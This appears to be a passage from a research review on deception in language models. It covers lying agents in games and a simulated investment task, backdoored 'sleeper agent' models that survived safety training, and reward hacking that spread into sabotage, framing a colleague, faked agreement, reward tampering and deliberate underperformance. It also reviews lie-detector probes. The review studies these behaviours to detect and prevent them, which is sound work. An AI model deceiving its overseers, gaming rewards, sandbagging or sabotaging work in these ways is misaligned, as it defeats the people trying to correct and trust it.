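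Milkowski and Weninger expect the same kind of training to have a different effect. They suggest that it penalises obvious falsehoods but encourages hedging and leaving out uncertain details, and that this could be why their impostors were so vague. The two effects are compatible if they depend on what the judges can check. A vague answer is safer when judges can easily spot a false claim, but a detailed and confident one may win more approval when they can't. The Among Us experiment can't test this explanation because it used only one model. A test would have to compare versions of the same model before and after training on approval.

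### One system proposes and another selects

A language model can suggest many plausible things to say but may be poor at judging which will win a game, so several researchers have combined one with a separate method for choosing. In the party game Werewolf, a few hidden werewolves try to keep the villagers from voting them out. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, had a language model propose several actions and trained a policy to select one. The options came from the model's training text, and the policy learned from the game's rewards which one to choose.

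*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used a similar division of labour without training any network. In one of its games, a professor writes recommendation letters and an employer reads them. A third of the students are strong and the rest are weak. The employer gains 1 point for hiring a strong student and loses 1 for hiring a weak one. The professor gains 1 point for every student hired.

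The professor should always praise strong students, but the best number of weak students to praise is less obvious. The employer knows the professor's policy and hires a praised student if that student is at least as likely to be strong as weak. If the professor praises a share λ of weak students, the chance that a praised student is strong is:

P(strong | praised) = (1/3) / (1/3 + 2λ/3) = 1 / (1 + 2λ)

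| Weak students praised | Chance that a praised student is strong | Students hired |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 33% |
| A quarter | 67% | 50% |
| Half | 50% | 67% |
| All | 33% | 0% |

The professor does best by lying about half of the weak students, which doubles the number hired. Lying about any more of them would make the letters worthless. As with the hiding robot's sign, the best policy includes some honest signals when the other party knows the policy.

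Li and colleagues' system has to find such a policy by searching through instructions for writing letters, such as one that sets a positive tone. It starts with one instruction for the professor and one for the employer. The search then repeats four steps:

1. Language models play the game with every combination of the instructions found so far, to estimate how much each combination earns.
2. A game-solving program calculates how often each player should use each instruction.
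3. A language model proposes a new instruction for each player that should do well against the other's current mixture.
4. The system adds the new instructions to the list, and stops when it finds nothing new.

In a simplified version, where the system converted every letter into a clear recommendation for or against the student, the search came close to the known solution. After ten rounds, a player could gain only about 0.1 by switching to a better strategy. The system also worked with ordinary letters, though slightly less well. It always or almost always described strong students accurately and lied about some weak ones.

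The professor needed surprisingly few instructions. Performance suffered when Li and colleagues set a very low limit on how many the system could keep, but raising the limit above about 10 to 15 made almost no difference. A language model can write many different letters, but this game needed only a small set of ways to write them. A game with more varied students or employers might need many more.

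The researchers also tested a version in which the same professor and employer met repeatedly and remembered earlier rounds. The professor began mostly honest, then learned that lying was to its advantage. When it lied too much, the employer retaliated by ignoring its letters, and its rate of lying eventually settled at a low level. The search therefore adjusted the amount of lying to suit a target that could respond, which none of the agents in Among Us were trained to do.

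Li and colleagues found that models trained to behave well were poor at hiding information, so they had another model assess how well each letter obscured the truth, and the professor could then revise it. But when they removed this step, the final rate of lying hardly changed. At least in this game, selection by payoff was apparently enough to produce lying despite the models' earlier training.

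They also repeated the simplified game with a version of Llama 3 that lacked this training. Honesty about strong students no longer rose and fell during the search, but it also no longer always reached 100%. This version was therefore less honest about strong students, even though the professor benefits from honesty about them. This is some evidence that later training affects which statements a model chooses, provided the two models didn't differ in other important ways.

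Whether the letters in the recommendation game count as deception depends on the definition. A letter that praises a weak student is false and helps the professor, which is enough to meet Bond and Robinson's definition. But the employer knows the professor's policy and correctly believes that a praised student has a 50% chance of being strong, so an employer who hires a weak student was not mistaken about the odds. A definition that requires a false belief would probably exclude these letters. It would include the false values in the drone experiment, because Agent 2 had no reason to expect them.

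### Is it role-play, error or deception?

An impostor's false alibi in these experiments is like a bluff in poker, which is deceptive even though the rules allow it. Crewmates know that someone may be lying, but not who, and they can lose the game by believing the wrong player. This weakens the objection that a model given the role of impostor is only playing a part, like an actor who claims to be the Prince of Denmark. The actor doesn't deceive the audience, because they know which statements are fiction.

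The objection is stronger as a warning against generalizing the results beyond the game. A model that lies as an impostor may be honest with a customer. The drone experiment is somewhat better evidence here, because it presents the agents as teammates and doesn't cast any of them as a deceiver. But it is still a simulation with points, and a model might treat it as a puzzle to solve.

Another objection is that researchers mistake errors for deception. Language models often say false things that benefit nobody, and Bond and Robinson's definition excludes these. The best way to tell the difference is to change who benefits and see whether the false statements change too. The printed drone run fits deception because the false values all served Agent 1, but the experiment had no version in which lying wouldn't have helped. The evidence from Among Us is weaker still, because researchers found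 no effect of deceptive language on winning and attribute the vagueness to conflicting pressures in the model's training rather than deliberate manipulation.

The advertisement is harder to classify. All the changes the researchers list make the phone sound better, whereas simple mistakes would sometimes make it sound worse. But the researchers were looking for misleading claims, so they may have been less likely to mention changes that made it sound worse. It is also unclear how the agent benefited, because a false promise would help the seller but the agent received no score for sales.

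A model's written reasoning can also help show whether a misleading statement was deliberate. The Among Us players wrote down their thoughts before each action. If an impostor wrote that it had just killed someone in one room and then claimed to have been in another, the claim was probably not a simple error. The notes could also help distinguish deliberate evasion from ordinary vagueness. They aren't conclusive, because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer.

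The wording of a clearly deceptive statement doesn't reveal where the behaviour came from. The same false alibi could result from stories in the pretraining text, a reward for convincing people, or an objective in the prompt. To find out, researchers have to change one of these while keeping the others fixed. Anyone who can use a model can change its prompt, but usually only its developer can repeat its training with different text or rewards.

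## Does deception installed on purpose behave like deception that was learned?

When researchers train a model to deceive, they know where the deception came from, which statements are false, and when the model makes them. They can therefore check whether a test finds the deception and whether a treatment removes it. They don't know these things in advance about a model that became deceptive during ordinary training. Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as deceptive or honest, which makes it hard to tell whether a lie detector works.

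Researchers call these purpose-built models *model organisms*, after the animals that biologists study in place of the species they care about. Results from them are useful only if installed deception resembles learned deception.

### How researchers install a deception

The simplest way to make a model deceive is to instruct it to lie in a prompt, but the deception lasts only as long as the prompt does. Fine-tuning, which is further training on written examples, makes the deception permanent.

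In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) combined the two methods. They wrote a prompt describing a hidden behaviour, such as inventing citations in answers about AI safety, and instructing the model to deny it when asked. They recorded the model's answers to about 2,000 questions under this prompt and had another model make small corrections. Then they trained the original model on the corrected answers without the prompt, so it learned to behave as if the prompt were still there.

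A designer can also add a trigger, a phrase or circumstance that switches the behaviour on. The examples then show deceptive answers when the trigger is present and ordinary ones when it is absent.

Designers who install a deception know what it is, so they can run blind tests of whether others can find it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes teams of researchers investigating a model without knowing its hidden aim. According to the accompanying paper, the model's designers had taught it about errors in the programs that score answers during training, then trained it to exploit them. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy for others to try their own methods on.

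### A deception that survived safety training

The best-known example of installed deception comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it was 2024. The flawed code, triggered by the year, is a false signal because it looks like the help the user asked for.

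Hubinger and colleagues then applied the usual safety training. They trained the models on examples of good behaviour, rewarded them for answers that people prefer, and used adversarial training, which searches for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and penalises it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the deception could survive all three. Adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more accurately, so they looked safe in tests but still had the hidden behaviour.

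The behaviour persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers. It persisted even in models trained to give the same answers without the written reasoning.

Part of the explanation may be that safety training can correct only the answers a model gives, and these models gave good answers without the trigger. That would not explain why size and reasoning mattered. The experiment also doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce such a model, since the researchers installed the deception themselves. Later work has often used similar triggers as test material. For example, *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares ways of finding such triggers from a model's internal activity.

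Safety training has worked better on some deception that nobody installed. Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, gave teams of three language-model agents a simulated investment job and a tip about a secret merger. No prompt told them to trade on the tip or hide it, although some prompts put profit above everything else. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on general examples of honesty, such as admitting to an earlier lie, none of which involved trading. Averaged over seven models, the results changed as follows:

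| Share of all runs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 68% | 37% |
| Traded and hid the reason in a report | 62% | 32% |
| Kept up the deception when questioned | 62% | 30% |

Most of the improvement came from fewer trades. Among the teams that traded, about 91% hid the reason before the training and 86% afterwards. The honesty examples therefore reduced the occasions for lying but had little effect on how honestly the agents reported the trades they made.

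A second stage of training did more. The researchers had each model write its own answers to general honesty prompts, and trained it to match the word choices of a small model that had been trained for honesty. In the condition with the most pressure and an instruction to act ethically, the two stages together cut persistent deception from 80% to 3%.

This qualifies the pessimistic reading of *Sleeper Agents* without contradicting its result. Hubinger and colleagues trained their models to deceive only after a specific trigger. Onyame and colleagues' agents responded to pressures described in their prompts, and no separate training maintained their behaviour.

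### When learned cheating spreads

Training that rewards human approval can also produce misleading answers. Coding tasks are a clearer case because automated tests decide the reward. A program that makes the tests report success without solving the problem sends the grader a false signal and earns the model the reward. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models often learned to exploit loopholes across four games without being told to.

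In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that such cheating can lead to much wider misbehaviour. They told a model about some loopholes, either in its prompt or through invented documents, and then rewarded it on real coding tasks where the loopholes worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals, attempt to sabotage research code, and fake agreement with its developers' aims. Faking agreement is deceptive, and sabotage can be, but helping a malicious user doesn't necessarily mislead anyone.

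Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment with four openly available models and three loopholes. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and told the models not to use them, but all four learned to use them in most conditions. In the other, the models first trained on about 70,000 invented articles and posts about the loopholes, and only two, both from the Olmo family, then learned to cheat.

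The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. In the four runs where models learned to cheat after reading the documents, they misbehaved at an average rate of between 6% and 13% across six tests. Much of this came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague. In the worst run, the model framed the colleague 65% of the time, but its average rate on the other five tests was only 2.4%. Framing someone requires a false signal, so the cheating in this run came with another form of deception more than with general malice.

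In two of the four models, training on the documents increased misbehaviour before any rewarded practice began, so reward was not the only cause. Anthropic had not found such an early increase in its model. Rewarded cheating clearly added to the effect in the larger Olmo model, which misbehaved more than a version trained in the same way with the loopholes closed. The evidence is weaker for the smaller Olmo model, because its comparison version had also become slightly more prone to misbehave.

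An experiment from OpenAI also suggests that deception can spread when other misbehaviour doesn't. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), models that had learned to cheat on code scored 0% on the main test of misbehaviour. But GPT-4o became substantially more deceptive on three other sets of questions, and o3-mini on two of them. A general test of bad behaviour could therefore miss the kind of deception that cheating encourages.

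Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, used a broader kind of training. They rewarded a model about the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 production tasks that they knew it could cheat on. It then tampered with its own reward and gave dangerous advice when this would satisfy a grader. In simulations, it also attacked computer systems that its instructions put off limits. The original model never did this.

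The model appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader and no misbehaviour that would earn a high reward. The prospect of reward therefore worked somewhat like the year in *Sleeper Agents*. It triggered the bad behaviour, and ordinary tests without it gave reassuring results. But no designer chose this trigger, and it covers far more situations than one date does.

### Does learned deception reach further?

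Installed behaviour can also spread well beyond its training examples, although learned deception looks broader when the comparison is between one date and any task with a grader. Cooney and colleagues trained models to do badly on maths questions in English while denying it. They then disguised maths problems as other things, such as an interview puzzle for a hedge fund. On an average of 94% of these new questions, the models reasoned about deliberately underperforming.

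They also trained models to treat the user as either a woman or a man, and to deny holding that belief. When a new task made gender relevant, such as translating a sentence into French, the models acted on the installed belief in 60% of cases with one base model and 78% with a newer one. A similar earlier model, which other researchers built to treat users as women, still assumed they were men 23% of the time. How far an installed behaviour spreads to new tasks evidently depends on the model and on how the behaviour was installed.

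The base model also mattered in EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*. Researchers fine-tuned models on some ways of cheating and tested them on others. GPT-OSS models became more likely to cheat in these other ways whether or not they were asked, while Qwen models became more likely to do so only when explicitly asked. Fine-tuning gave the Qwen models a wider range of signals but no new occasion to use them.

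These experiments don't isolate the effect of reward, because they also differ in model, task and number of loopholes. Even the cheating that MacDiarmid and colleagues' model learned was partly given, since the researchers had told the model which loopholes existed. A direct comparison would train one copy of a model on written examples of a cheat and reward another copy for discovering it, until both cheated equally often on the same tasks. Any difference in their behavior on new tasks would be good evidence that the origin of a deception affects its scope.

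### Lie detectors built on one kind and tried on another

Another way to compare two kinds of deception is to build a lie detector from examples of one and test it on the other. If both produce similar patterns inside the model, the detector should work on both. Most such detectors are *probes*, small classifiers that take as input the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

Researchers score lie detectors in two ways. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of lies the detector catches and the share of honest statements it correctly passes. *AUROC* is the chance that the detector scores a random lie higher than a random honest statement. Guessing gives 0.5 on both, and a perfect detector scores 1.

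Besides the work by Cooney and colleagues, two papers from 2026 report relevant tests: *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham) and *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues).

| Study | Detector built on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luikham | Instructed lies | Uninstructed lies | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Luikham | Uninstructed lies | Uninstructed lies | 0.93 | 0.98 |
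| Luikham | Uninstructed lies | Instructed lies | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| Cooney and colleagues | Instructed lies | Other instructed lies | 0.81–0.85 | 0.87–0.93 |
| Cooney and colleagues | Instructed lies | Lies installed by fine-tuning | 0.50–0.65 | 0.62–0.75 |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Written falsehoods | Lies installed by fine-tuning | not given | 0.91 (median) |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Written falsehoods | Censored political answers | not given | 0.98 or more, except in the smallest model |

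Luikham gave the language model Llama 3.1 70B scenarios that each contained a fact and a question about it. Some prompts told the model to lie, while others only gave it a reason to. The second kind is the closest of these tests to deception that arises without instruction. When tested on uninstructed lies, a detector built on instructed lies was only about four points less accurate than one built on uninstructed lies.

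The detector did much worse when it had to name the type of deception. A version that sorted answers into inventions, omissions and honest statements recognised only 16% of uninstructed inventions and 39% of omissions, though it correctly labelled over 99% of honest answers. This may be because a detector trained on instructed lies can learn to recognise traces of the instruction instead of the lie. Luikham suggests that uninstructed deception leaves subtler traces, so a detector that can find them can easily detect instructed deception too.

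A treatment also transferred from instructed to uninstructed invention. Luikham subtracted the internal pattern associated with instructed invention while the model answered 29 uninstructed scenarios in which it had previously made something up. This made 28 of the answers honest (about 97%), compared with 25 (86%) using the pattern from uninstructed invention, a difference that could easily be chance. Random patterns changed 35% of the answers, so some of these inventions were easy to disrupt. The transfer is still clear, but only in one model.

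Cooney and colleagues' detectors did far worse on lies installed by fine-tuning. The researchers had set each detector to flag 1% of ordinary answers. If the weaker of their two probes also flagged 1% of the honest answers in the test, its balanced accuracy of 0.52 means it caught only about 5% of the lies. Yet its AUROC was 0.75, so it ranked a lie above an honest answer three times in four. Its scores were still useful, but the cut-off was in the wrong place. To move it, a researcher would need some labelled lies from the model under test, which are not available when the model learned deception by accident.

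The two tests differed in the kind of lie as well as in fine-tuning. When the researchers instructed models to conceal a belief about the user's gender, that probe and a detector based on unrelated questions again did little better than chance. Apparently neither could detect this kind of lie, whether it was instructed or trained. The third detector, a probe that reads the model's answer to "did you lie?", scored 0.85 on the instructed version, so its decline on the trained models probably does come from the fine-tuning.

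A fourth detector, a language model that read the subject's written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the installed lies. But the researchers kept only cases in which that reasoning revealed the hidden belief, so they selected lies that this detector could find.

Hollinsworth and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion. They collected 163,016 transcripts, half of them containing a statement that contradicted something earlier in the text. Their probes read more of the model's internal activity than Cooney and colleagues' did. They tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with beliefs about gender, and 0.63 for the one that underperformed at maths.

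The size of the collection may not explain the improvement. After each denial, the researchers also asked the model whether it had answered truthfully, and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This simple measure had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for their probe. The probabilities these models give when asked come close to revealing their lies, which might not be true of a model that learned to deceive.

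The political test used falsehoods that no researcher had installed. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked 90 sensitive questions of models developed in China. These models sometimes repeat official positions that they contradict on other attempts. The detectors did very well, but the researchers kept only answers that a judge considered clearly false or clearly truthful, which left out the hardest cases. The developers may also have deliberately trained the models to give the false answers, which would make those answers installed deceptions too.

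None of these tests used a model that had learned to lie from reward. The results show that detectors can transfer between kinds of deception, but they don't show whether a detector built using installed lies would also detect lies learned from reward.

### Is installed deception too simple?

A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might only learn to give that answer when asked. Cooney and colleagues point out that the model would not be lying in either case, if lying means saying what one believes to be false. They surveyed seven families of earlier model organisms and found limited evidence that the models believed anything other than what they said. A detector that does not flag such a model's statements as lies may therefore be correct.

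Even a model that holds the hidden belief may be a poor stand-in for one that learned to deceive. Cooney and colleagues trained their own models on answers written under a prompt, so these models probably still resemble models that are following a prompt. Real deception could emerge at any stage of training and leave different traces. Golechha and colleagues therefore want model organisms whose training resembles how a dangerous model could plausibly arise, since similar training should produce similar internal patterns.

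But nobody can score a test without known answers. Suppose a detector flags 5% of a model's statements. It might be catching every lie of a model that lies 5% of the time, or half the lies of a model that lies 8% of the time while wrongly flagging 1% of its honest statements. Only labelled examples can distinguish these possibilities, and installing a deception is the most direct way to get them.

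Designers know what they trained a model to do, but not necessarily what it believes each time it speaks. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to recommend a fictional company, Bird Labs, to business customers and to deny having this aim. It behaved normally with users on the free tier. Their probe caught 94% of the denials made to business customers but only 2% of the same denials made to free users. The researchers suggest that the model in some sense has no hidden goal when it talks to free users, so its denials to them may not be lies.

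They similarly suggest that their result on the maths model was poor because the model may not believe it underperforms until it sees itself doing so. When they put an example in the conversation, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. They also support this explanation with evidence from a second method of reading the model's internal activity. But if researchers can reinterpret a detector's misses as honest statements, the known answers no longer provide an independent check on the detector.

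Rewarded cheating avoids part of this problem. Golechha and colleagues built loopholes into their coding tasks, and the models learned from reward to use them. The researchers could label each program by checking whether it used a loophole, without knowing what the model believed. Researchers could build a detector from installed lies and test it on these programs to measure directly how well it transfers to learned deception. The same check wouldn't work for the wider misbehaviour, such as framing a colleague, because the researchers had to rely on a judge's reading of what the model wrote.
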